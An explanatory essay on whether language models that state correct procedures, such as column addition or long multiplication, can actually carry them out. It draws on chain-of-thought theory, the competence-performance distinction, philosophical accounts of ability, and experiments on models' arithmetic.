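# Whether a Language Model That Outputs Correct Procedures Is Competent to Carry Them Out

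## What a language model does when it outputs a procedure

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on very large collections of human writing, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use them. When a user asks how to add two numbers on paper or put a list in alphabetical order, the model usually outputs a correct procedure, which is a finite set of rules that specifies each step from an input to a result. Outputting a correct procedure does not obviously show that the model can carry it out on new inputs and over many steps without error.

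A bookkeeper who reads a language model's correct explanation of how to reconcile two ledgers may well trust the reconciled figures the model outputs next. But a model can explain the procedure correctly and still get the figures wrong, so an evaluator who grades only the explanation can pass a model that makes these errors. Grading only a single figure can also mislead, because a model that gets it wrong might be one that would have got it right with room to write out the steps.

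### Tokens and forward passes

A model handles text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that includes common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks, and digits or groups of digits. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example sentence about the city of Leiden, in which one common method keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

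Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers (the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12). In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, and a small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the transformer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token.

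The surrounding software picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write this as

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad x_{n+2} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n,x_{n+1})$$

where TF is the whole transformer and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the prompt. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one pass to the next. The only difference is that the text is one token longer.

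### Written steps as working memory

This design is awkward for procedures. A forward pass has the same number of layers whatever the question, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, however long the input is. Many procedures need more sequential steps as the input grows. For example, when a list of instructions rearranges five cups in a row, each instruction applies to the order the previous one left, and no one knows a general way to keep the number of sequential steps from growing with the list.

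Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called AC⁰ if it answers immediately. These are roughly the functions that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a constant number of stages, however long the input. If the transformer can first write T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, provided that the lists of numbers inside it grow slightly with the input. The cup problem is outside AC⁰, but the transformer can solve it if the number of intermediate tokens can grow in proportion to the list of instructions.

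Their experiments agreed with the theory. Shallow transformers could do modular addition, which a machine can do largely in parallel, without written steps. On rearrangements, repeated squaring and the evaluation of logic circuits, transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed, while those with written steps succeeded with a modest number of layers.

A theorem of this kind concerns what a model could do with some setting of its parameters. Training may not find that setting, so the theorem does not establish whether a particular model executes a particular procedure.

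The text a model writes also serves as storage. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape on which it can overwrite symbols. A transformer has no such changeable memory, but *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains that intermediate tokens can make up for the lack. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how this works in proofs that a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine. The tokens record the history of the computation, and each new pass recovers the current state from that history. The model adds to this record without changing earlier entries. In a long sum, for example, it writes "carry 1" and looks it up in a later pass.

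*Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021) trained models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Some models learned to output only the sum, and others learned to write out the steps of long addition first, in a "scratchpad". Above a certain size, the scratchpad models solved the task, while the others failed even at the largest size. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones.

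Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can draw on while answering. In 2022, Wei and colleagues elicited it from a general-purpose model just by putting worked solutions in the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 16% to 47%.

There is some direct evidence that the written tokens store values. Experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that they behave much like variables in a program, though the experiments tested only one small model on two artificial tasks. But a model can also do useful computation that doesn't appear in the text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers that produced only rows of dots before answering were as accurate on certain tasks as transformers that wrote a real chain of thought. Dots can't fully replace written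 steps, because a transformer that uses them stays within TC⁰, a class of parallel computations slightly wider than AC⁰, while real written steps can take it beyond that class.

### Reasoning models and tool calls

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces many attempts at a problem in a field such as mathematics or programming, a checking function marks each answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, made the approach popular. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a version of it began to write more text per problem and to re-examine its first approach, though nobody had programmed it to. In the basic form of the method, the reward depends on the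 outcome, so the model is not penalized for a bad step on the way to a right answer.

Tool calls work differently, because they move part of the job out of the model. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a short Python program with an instruction to run it. Separate software detects the request, runs the program and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Some commercial chatbots do this for calculations, since a Python interpreter follows the program more reliably than a language model would, and with less computation. A correct figure on the screen may therefore be evidence about the model and the interpreter together, because the interpreter may have done all the arithmetic.

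### Four outputs for 36 + 59

People use the phrase "giving the procedure" for at least four kinds of output. Column addition of 36 and 59 illustrates the differences between them.

A language model can state the rules for column addition: "Write one number under the other with the units aligned. Starting on the right, add the digits in each column and any carry. Write down the last digit of that sum, and if the sum is 10 or more, carry 1 to the next column on the left. If a carry remains after the last column, write it in front." These rules don't mention any particular numbers to add, such as 36 and 59.

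Or the model can write a trace, the steps for one particular input:

```
36 + 59    carry 0    6 + 9 + 0 = 15    write 5, carry 1
3 + 5      carry 1    3 + 5 + 1 = 9     write 9, carry 0
no digits left, carry 0, stop
95
```

The layout resembles the worked examples in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), which spell out the remaining digits and the carry on every line. The training examples in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) vary in how much they spell out. Some give just the sum, some include a short trace with only the written digit and the carry, and some include a longer trace that also lists the remaining digits.

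A third possibility is a program that follows the rules:

```
def add(a, b):                  # lists of digits, units first
    carry, out = 0, []
    for i in range(max(len(a), len(b))):
        s = carry
        if i < len(a): s += a[i]
        if i < len(b): s += b[i]
        out.append(s % 10)
        carry = s // 10
    if carry: out.append(carry)
    return out
```

Given `[6, 3]` and `[9, 5]`, it returns `[5, 9]`, which is 95 with the units first. But it returns nothing until something runs it. (The one-line program `36 + 59` also produces 95, by whatever method the computer uses for addition, so it gets the sum without following these rules.)

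Finally, the model can return only the result, 95. The forward passes may have produced those digits by column addition, another method or recall of a familiar sum. The output looks the same in each case, so finding out which one the model used requires examining its internals.

Any of the four can be right while another is wrong. A model can state the carrying rule correctly and then write 3 + 5 = 8 in the second line of its trace, which gives 85. It can get every line of the trace right and then copy the digits in the order it wrote them, which gives 59. It can also reach the correct answer, 95, through two errors that cancel, by leaving out the carry and miscalculating 3 + 5 as 9.

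A correct trace does not show that the stated rules are correct. If the stated rule is always to carry 1 from the units to the tens, the trace for 36 + 59 is flawless, but the same rule gives 93 for 32 + 51 instead of 83. Similarly, a program missing the line that writes out the last carry still handles 36 + 59, but it returns 25 for 66 + 59 instead of 125. A model could also write the correct program and, with no interpreter to run it, answer 85 for 36 + 59 instead of 95.

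So it matters which output a test scores. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, gave models the rules of 30 textbook algorithms in ordinary English, each with specific inputs, and had them write the trace. They put the first step of the trace into the prompt, because otherwise a model might just rephrase the rules. They counted an attempt as correct if the value in its last line was correct. GPT-4 did well on the algorithms without heavy numerical work, which is decent evidence that it could follow stated rules on short inputs. But they would also have counted a trace with two cancelling errors as correct.

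### Why training on text might separate them

A model gets most of its initial training, called pretraining, from predicting text that people have already written. The training procedure adjusts the parameters $\Theta$ to make the sum

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

as large as possible, where $u_i$ is the token that actually came next and the $k$ tokens before it are the context. A textbook's explanation of carrying enters this sum as a string of tokens. A pupil's worked example enters it in just the same way. Nothing in the formula marks the first as a rule and the second as an application of it.

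A language model can become good at writing both explanations and worked traces of a procedure without being able to execute it. Explanations of column addition closely resemble one another, and predicting their wording takes no arithmetic. Much of a trace is also stock phrasing, and only certain digits depend on the calculation. A model that has learned the phrasing will produce something that looks like a worked sum even if those digits are wrong.

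Pretraining also differs from use in a way that could especially hurt long traces. If the model predicts 8 where the training text has 9, training penalises the guess and continues from the 9. In use, an incorrect 8 stays in the text, and later steps build on it. Reinforcement learning narrows this difference because it trains the model on continuations of its own output.

None of this shows that models can't carry out procedures. The digits of an answer are tokens too, and when there are too many sums to memorise, the best way to predict the digits is to compute them. Training on worked examples could therefore teach execution, and it sometimes seems to, since the scratchpad models handled sums longer than any they had trained on. The argument from training data shows that a model could output a procedure without being able to carry it out, but experiments are needed to find out how often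 this happens, for which procedures and at what length.

Van Duijn and colleagues think the split between stating a procedure and following it has already been observed, and they call it the knowing-doing gap. In their account, a model readily writes the right algorithm in Python but then fails to follow it, making errors as the variables change value. The experiments they cite are from 2024 and 2025, so the models are now old, and the tasks include games in which a system must track a changing position. They also concede that people have the same trouble. Most adults who can explain long division might still make a mistake when dividing 12345 by 42, and few observers would conclude from one mistake that they lack competence, meaning the capacity to get such divisions right under suitable conditions.

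## What competence means, and the argument from correct output to competence

### Competence and performance

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, meaning knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, meaning use of the language on particular occasions. The two differ whenever someone loses track of a long sentence or makes a slip of the tongue. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that linguists in Chomsky's tradition therefore treat speech as imperfect evidence about grammar, because memory limits and distractions also affect what people say.

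Psychologists extended the distinction to other abilities, and the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He treated competence as a system's internal knowledge and performance as the behaviour that expresses it. He argued that a person and a machine with the same ability can score differently on a test of it because the test constrains them differently.

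Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the distinction between performance and competence with two students. One lacks the competence but gets the exam answers right by cheating, while the other knows the material but fails because of anxiety. A student can therefore be more or less competent than their score suggests.

They also define the terms without referring to knowledge, because they expect some readers to object that talk of a model's "knowledge" already treats it as a person. In this wording, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A pocket calculator can be competent at addition in this sense, whether or not it knows anything.

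An evaluator still has to choose the standard and the conditions. The standard for a sum could be the right total, or the right total reached by column addition. A calculator that works in binary meets only the first standard. As for conditions, it seems fair to give a person dividing 12345 by 42 a pen and paper, but not a calculator, which would do the dividing. By the same reasoning, a language model should probably get room to write, but it is less clear that it should get a Python interpreter.

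Whether a model is competent depends partly on what counts as part of the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the core function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. They treat the prompt, the method of picking tokens and any attached software as background conditions rather than parts of the model. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest that anything an evaluator holds fixed across all tests can count as part of the model. A company that always runs its model with an interpreter can therefore sensibly ask whether the combination adds correctly.

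Millière doubts that linguists' distinction between competence and performance applies to models in quite the same sense. Many human failures have temporary causes, such as distraction, that experimenters can identify and remove. He thinks the closest parallel in a model occurs when several circuits compete to influence the output, so that the network contains a computation that doesn't always show in its behaviour.

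### What it takes to have a capability

AI researchers usually say "capability" where psychologists say "competence". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) treats competence as having a capability and performance as successfully showing it. But researchers don't agree on what it means to have a capability. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar, Saparov and colleagues complain that the field settles such disputes informally. One group reports a high score, and another finds a surprising failure or a peculiarity in the test questions that could produce the score without the capability. Anwar and colleagues propose several accounts of having a capability that are more exact.

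On the domain account, a capability claim has the form

$$f|_A \approx g$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a function that does the task perfectly, such as addition, and $A$ is a set of inputs. The formula means that the model's outputs closely match those of $g$ for inputs in $A$. An example would be the claim that a model adds any two whole numbers of up to eight digits. The attraction is that whoever makes the claim has to state how far it extends.

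*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages over different questions and different wordings of the prompt, and counts a capability as present if the average stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers each task separately and counts a model as capable of it only if the probability of success reaches a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. The two definitions can give different results. A model that always solves 60% of sums and never solves the rest could pass the test based on the average, yet under the second definition it would be incapable of 40% of the sums.

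The hard part of the domain account is choosing $A$. A program that always prints 95 adds perfectly over all pairs of numbers that sum to 95. Few people would call this a capability for addition, so $A$ has to be a reasonable set, but the formula doesn't specify what makes a set reasonable. The domain of a real model's capability can also be hard to state in advance. Anwar and colleagues mention that GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted less accurately when the correct answer was an improbable number, such as 83, than when it was a probable one, such as 100.

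Anwar and colleagues' internal account treats a capability as a function that some part of the network computes. A model can add if it contains a circuit (a sub-network) that adds, whether or not that circuit is active at the time. This is useful for safety because developers may want to know what a model could do after someone trains it further. The account is harder to accept when the circuit never affects the output. Suppose a network contains a flawless adding circuit, but later layers always discard its result, so the model gets every sum wrong under every prompt. On the internal account this model can add, though a bookkeeper who needs ledgers reconciled would surely say it can't.

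They also describe an account modelled on intelligence research, in which a capability is a statistical factor that explains why some models score higher than others across many tasks. They warn that such a factor may not correspond to anything we would recognise as a capability. The factor also depends on differences between models, so if every model added equally well, no factor for addition would appear.

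### "If it tried"

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They reach this proposal by repairing a naive test, in which an evaluator asks one question and credits the model with the ability if the answer is right. UNIFORM, an imaginary program that picks every token at random, would sometimes pass this test, so they require the model to succeed reliably over many questions. But a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model fail many questions, so they require reliable success only under some set of background conditions. They think most practitioners implicitly hold this view.

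A correct output can still be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is the right sum, but only because it followed the earlier instruction.

Their definition therefore adds a condition about what best explains the model's output. For example, a model can add if there are background conditions under which the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the model was adding, then the output is the right sum. They call meeting this added condition "trying", but they take no position on whether models have intentions.

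They suggest testing for this by changing the input. Changing 23 to 24 changes the sum, so a model that is adding should change its output. Changing "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" doesn't change the sum, so the output should stay the same. The model instructed to output 57 fails the check with 24. An output that passes both checks but is wrong counts as a failed attempt. The evaluator discards the outputs that don't count as attempts and calculates how often the rest succeed.

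A single score combines how often a model tries a task with how often it succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin separate the two. They think that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often the chatbots try, and leaves their chance of success when they do try largely intact. They think chain-of-thought prompting raises the chance of success without affecting whether the model tries.

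The hard case is a model trained so thoroughly not to attempt a task that no prompt could get it to try. Intuitively it has lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value in this case. Their repair, borrowed from work on human abilities, requires that the model have some action practically available that would typically lead to success. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces a suitable output. This handles the extreme case, but someone still has to decide how improbable an output can be before it no longer counts as available.

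The domain and conditional accounts work well together for column addition. An evaluator can name a range of number lengths and then check that the model's outputs in that range are attempts at adding. Neither account settles how the model produces the digits, and behavioural checks can't distinguish two processes that always give the same outputs.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then acting on it. He argued that a boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the moves doesn't know how to play, while another boy may play properly without being able to recite the rules.

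Ryle's main argument was a regress. A person can consult a rule well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one. If consulting a rule well required consulting a second rule, consulting the second would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act. So a person must be able to do some things without first consulting a rule.

The same regress arises for a model that outputs the rule "if the sum is 10 or more, carry 1". To apply it to 36 + 59, the model has to pick out the units column, add 6 and 9 to get 15, and add the carry to the tens column. It could also output rules for each of these operations, but it would then have to apply those rules.

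Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposing view, intellectualism, in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride, and grasps this practically rather than as a description in a manual. Stanley and Williamson answered the regress by denying that people must consult knowledge before using it. A person who turns a doorknob to leave a room uses the knowledge that this opens the door, usually without thinking about it.

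Stanley and Williamson also separated knowing how to do something from being able to do it. On their view, a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play the piano, and a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she can't do herself.

Philosophers frequently debate whether knowing how reduces to knowing that (Wang 2016, *Beyond knowing that*). We don't need to settle that debate to address the question about language models, because neither view implies that a system that states a procedure correctly must be competent to carry it out. Ryle thought that reciting rules falls short of ability. Stanley and Williamson could agree, because a recitation need not involve the practical grasp they require, and because they hold that someone can know how to do something and still be unable to do it. A correct statement could still be good evidence of competence if systems that produce correct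 statements can usually apply them as well.

### Block's table

Ryle's chess player makes his own moves, but the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that makes only correct moves without working any of them out. He used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that a system is intelligent if it is disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints its next line. For an hour, it would pass as an intelligent conversation partner. Block thought the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

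An addition table of the same kind would have one row for every pair of numbers up to a certain length. Each row could hold the sum and a written trace showing every carry. Given 36 and 59, the machine would find the row and print correct column addition without adding anything. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle a new case.

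The example shows that correct outputs over a finite range, however many there are, do not prove what process produced them, whether those outputs are answers or steps. It doesn't show that any actual system works this way or that behaviour is worthless as evidence.

It also doesn't show that the table lacks every competence. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. They think it would be fair to say that he could do this if he had memorised every Ming vase. Much of their apparent disagreement with Millière and Rathkopf goes away once someone states the standard and the domain. A complete addition table for numbers of up to eight digits meets the standard "gives the right sum" in that range, because there are no new cases there. It doesn't meet the standard "carries out column addition", and it has no row for numbers with nine digits.

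An obvious reply is that such tables couldn't physically exist. There are $10^n$ whole numbers with at most $n$ digits, counting zero, so a full table has

$$10^n \times 10^n = 10^{2n}$$

rows. Eight digits need $10^{16}$ rows, which is already far more than a language model has parameters. Forty digits need $10^{80}$, close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's table of conversations would be impossibly large too. He answered that his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a machine that was merely conceivable was enough to refute it.

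That is a fair answer to his opponents, but the table's size matters a lot to anyone testing a real model. A model that gets randomly chosen forty-digit sums right can't be looking them up whole, so it must be computing them somehow. The realistic worry is that it uses a much smaller table combined with shortcuts. Column addition also uses a table, the hundred sums of two single digits, which people memorize. The rule for combining those sums makes column addition a general method, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model has that rule or something that matches it on the inputs tested so far.

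### The argument premise by premise

The bookkeeper who reads a correct explanation and then trusts the figures is making an inference. It starts from the observation that the model outputs a correct procedure and ends with the conclusion that the model is competent to carry the procedure out. Getting from one to the other takes up to five assumptions:

1. What the model can state, it can apply.
2. If it succeeds on short cases, it will succeed on long ones.
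3. If it succeeds once, it will succeed repeatedly.
4. Its success on the tested inputs reflects a general rule.
5. The steps it writes are how it reaches the answer.

Inferring competence from an output doesn't always require all of these assumptions. If the model only states the rules for column addition, nobody has seen it add anything, so the inference depends first on the assumption that it can apply the rules. A trace for 36 + 59 at least appears to show the model adding, but it is only one case, with two-digit numbers. If the model gives only the answer, 95, there are no written steps, so the assumption about steps isn't needed. A program, like stated rules, leaves open whether the model can apply it.

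People rely on similar assumptions about one another all the time, usually without trouble. For example, a teacher might ask a pupil to explain carrying and then watch the pupil do a few sums on the board.

A pupil's explanation of carrying is good evidence that the pupil can do it, because pupils normally learn to carry by doing sums and being corrected, and become able to state the rule only along the way or later. A pupil could memorise the wording without having done any sums, but this takes effort, and anyone could find out by setting the pupil a single sum. The ski instructor shows that adults can sometimes explain more than they can do, although she could probably do much of what she teaches.

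How a pupil does on a few short sums is also good evidence of how they would do on longer ones. A ten-digit sum repeats the operations of a two-digit sum, and the pupil writes down the digits and carries, so they don't need a better memory. More columns mean more chances to slip, but a pupil who notices that can slow down and check.

The assumption about repetition concerns chance. The sum of two two-digit numbers has 179 possible values, from 20 to 198, so a blind guess is unlikely to be right even once. People who can add also don't usually lose the ability overnight. But software often picks a language model's tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the effect on scores with an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each and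 succeeds on 60% of its attempts overall. The model might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, in which case it is completely reliable on the tasks it can do. Or it might solve nine tasks at least once but none all four times, in which case it can do nearly everything but can't do any of it reliably.

The fourth assumption is that the correct answers come from a general method. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and hardly anyone memorises many sums beyond the single digits. A pupil who gets several unfamiliar sums right is therefore almost certainly using a method, and since the pupil learned it at school, it is probably the usual one. In principle the pupil could be following a strange rule, like Saul Kripke's "quus", that agrees with addition on every sum so far and departs from it later, but teachers don't worry about this. This assumption is different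 from the one about length, because a system can have the general rule and still fail on long inputs as small errors accumulate.

The written steps usually also help the pupil reach the answer. Most people need to write the carry down, or at least hold it in mind, to get the next column right. A pupil who copies the working from a neighbour, like Millière and Rathkopf's cheating student, doesn't use the steps to get the answer, and the teacher can catch this by setting a new sum. If a system doesn't reach its answers through the steps it writes, checking every line shows that the lines are correct but reveals much less about what it will do next time.

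In people, these links tend to hold together because they have a common cause. Practice with sums produces the ability to explain them, to do longer and unfamiliar ones, and to do them again tomorrow, which is why a teacher can rely on such a short test. Millière and Rathkopf point out that inferences in human psychology depend on many background assumptions about how people work, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that these hold for language models. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about opacity, arguing that an evaluator who gives a model the same test as a person can't take the same things for granted about what produced the answers. The argument from correct output is reasonable if its premises hold, but people rarely state those premises because they rarely need to when judging other people.

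### The inference from failure

The converse argument is that a model isn't competent to carry out a procedure because it failed to do so. The anxious student is a counterexample, so this argument needs assumptions too. The model must have been attempting the procedure and not some other task, under suitable conditions. Its failure must not have been a chance slip or been caused by something else the test required (Millière and Rathkopf call such causes auxiliary factors).

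*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar questions, because a single failed question does not show why the model failed. The model may have erred by chance on that attempt, the question may have been ambiguous, or the scoring software may have misread a correct answer. Under this definition, neither one success nor one failure is enough to determine whether a model has a capability.

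Even a stable pattern of failure has more than one possible explanation. Anwar and colleagues note that a low benchmark score does not show whether a model lacks a capability or has it but fails to understand or adopt what the user intends. Safety training can also suppress a capability the model still has. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or an intervention on the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. This boundary is not always clear. Anwar and colleagues observe that a prompt explaining multiplication in exhaustive detail to a model that can only add may teach it to multiply rather than reveal that it already could.

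On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has an ability if there is at least one set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Finding one such set establishes the ability, but a model that fails under ten different prompts might still succeed under an eleventh. Ruling out the ability would require an argument that covers all the conditions, and even Li and colleagues' theorem covers only transformers that answer immediately. Evaluators can rarely prove anything so general about a particular model, so they search for a reasonable time and then draw a provisional conclusion.

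Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. Psychologists studying humans use it both to discount lucky successes and to excuse unrepresentative failures, while researchers studying language models use it almost entirely to discount successes. They suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish to restrain exaggerated claims about AI, but they don't think one bias is a good way to correct another.

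A model might be able to reconcile ledgers under some other prompt, but that ability doesn't help a bookkeeper whose accounting software always uses the same prompt and produces wrong figures. Harding and Sharadin accommodate this by letting an evaluator ask about a specific deployment, with the prompt and everything else the user can't change held fixed. A model can then have the general ability to reconcile ledgers but lack the ability to do it in that software.

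## Stating a procedure and applying it

To infer competence from correct output, one must first assume that a model can apply any procedure it can state. Zhang (2025) gives a counterexample in *Comprehension Without Competence*. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also answered that 9.11 is larger and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet when asked how to compare decimals, both models correctly described lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right.

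Claude used the same two numbers as a worked example in its explanation and correctly concluded that 9.90 > 9.11, so it applied the rule in one setting and failed to in another. On Harding and Sharadin's account, Claude would have the ability if it succeeded reliably under some set of conditions, but one worked example can't establish that. Zhang offers the case as an illustration and doesn't say how often the error occurs. Reading the numbers as version numbers might excuse a wrong answer to a vague question about which is "bigger", but not the error in the subtraction, which should give −0.79.

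### Why Zhang thinks the gap is built in

Zhang calls this pattern "computational split-brain syndrome". He argues that the transformer architecture and training on next-token prediction together make it unavoidable, and he supports this with claims about how models represent numbers, how they compute and how they store instructions.

The claim about representation is that a model sees 9.11 in training as a date, a software version and a quantity, so the list of numbers that represents it becomes a compromise between these uses. Zhang had the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, continue the phrase "9.11 is a". It produced words such as "day" and "tragedy", whereas "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". He also measured the distances between the lists for different numbers and found that they didn't follow numerical order, with 10 closer to 1 (a distance of 0.20)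 than to 9 (0.55).

The continuations show that Llama 2 associates 9.11 with a date, but not that this association interferes when the model compares numbers. The distances have a simpler explanation: Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so 10 begins with the token for 1, and 9.11 has no token of its own whose meaning training could blur. (Zhang also writes that 6 is closer to 10 than to 7, but he gives the distance to 10 as 0.59 and the distance to 7 as 0.40.) McLeish and colleagues (2024) greatly improved transformers' arithmetic by changing how the input represents numbers. Zhang replies that they trained their models only on arithmetic. If that is why their method worked, the obstacle is the mixed training text and not the architecture.

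Zhang's claim about computation concerns a single forward pass. Attention only mixes information from tokens already present, so he argues that the small network in each layer must supply the answer to 43 × 78. He proves that a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, computes a function made of flat pieces. The product $xy$ is curved, so no such network can multiply all pairs of real numbers exactly. Zhang concludes that training fills these networks with memorised results. As evidence, he followed ten multiplications and ten additions through Llama 2 and found that the internal state at the answer position gradually came to resemble the final layer's output.

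That resemblance would also grow in a network that ran an exact algorithm a little at a time, so it doesn't favour memorisation. The proof is narrower than the conclusion, too. Addition is linear and comparing two numbers takes only a subtraction, so the proof has no bearing on 9.9 and 9.11. Nor does it cover Llama 2, whose small networks use gated units. These multiply two readings of the input together, after passing one of them through the function $\mathrm{swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. If we ignore the rescaling between layers, as Zhang does, two gated units are enough for an exact product:

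$$\mathrm{swish}(x)\,y-\mathrm{swish}(-x)\,y=xy$$

This shows only that Llama 2's architecture doesn't rule out multiplying in this way, not that the model does so. Zhang concedes that his analysis may not hold for units other than ReLU.

Zhang claims that instruction and execution are separate inside a language model. Because next-token prediction treats explanations and worked examples alike, he argues, nothing in training makes the explanations guide the worked examples. He wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, an equation such as 56 × 76 = 4256, and a sentence stating the result in words. In Llama 2's internal representations, the instructions clustered together, well away from the other two forms.

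But instructions differ from equations in length and vocabulary, so even a model that followed every instruction perfectly would probably represent them differently. The equations also already contained their answers, so Llama 2 had nothing to execute. The experiment shows that the model represents the two kinds of text differently, but not that this difference causes errors.

### Multiplication with the steps supplied

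Zhang's multiplication experiment is better evidence because it tests stating a procedure separately from applying it. He first told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers without breaking the problem down. On five-digit numbers, Claude got 10.5% right and the others got none. On ten-digit numbers, all three scored zero.

He then asked the models to write instructions for breaking each multiplication into smaller products. All three did this correctly for five-digit numbers. For ten-digit numbers, Claude and Gemini still made no errors, while GPT-4o got 65% of the steps right.

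Finally, Zhang gave the models a correct breakdown of each problem and had them carry it out without tools or self-correction. On five-digit numbers, Claude solved 20 of 20 problems, Gemini solved 19, and GPT-4o solved one. GPT-4o got at least 95% of the individual products right but made errors when adding them. On ten-digit numbers, no model solved any problems. Claude and Gemini still got at least 95% of the individual steps right, but made an error in the final addition every time.

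GPT-4o's results on five-digit multiplication are a clear counterexample to the assumption that a model can apply a procedure it can state. Claude could do both, and since both models are transformers, architecture alone can't explain the difference. The failures on ten-digit numbers look more like a problem with long calculations than an inability to apply a stated procedure, because the models followed most of the instructions correctly. Under ordinary prompts, the same models got perfect scores by using an external tool to multiply.

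### Whether written steps close the gap

Zhang expects the gap to persist across model families and sizes, though his experiments cover only a few families. He limits his main analysis to models without tools or "explicit reasoning scaffolds". He thinks reasoning models probably face similar constraints, but leaves testing this to future work.

The theory of chain of thought gives his prediction little support. According to Li and colleagues, a model that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which includes adding and comparing two numbers but not multiplying numbers of unlimited length. (Zhang also places multiplication outside the wider class TC⁰, but whole-number multiplication is a standard example of a problem in TC⁰.) This limit no longer applies once the model can write intermediate tokens. Long multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes roughly $n^2$ single-digit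 operations, so a number of intermediate tokens proportional to $n^2$ is enough in principle.

Zhang accepts that written steps extend what a transformer can compute, but describes them as "compensatory rather than curative". He cites a result by Peng and colleagues (2024) that some problems that repeatedly apply one function to the output of another need impractically long chains of thought. But this limit on length would apply equally to a model that followed every instruction it wrote. It also seems odd to say that someone who multiplies with pen and paper is only compensating for an inability to multiply. If the conditions for competence include room to write, a model that reliably gets the product by writing out the steps is competent.

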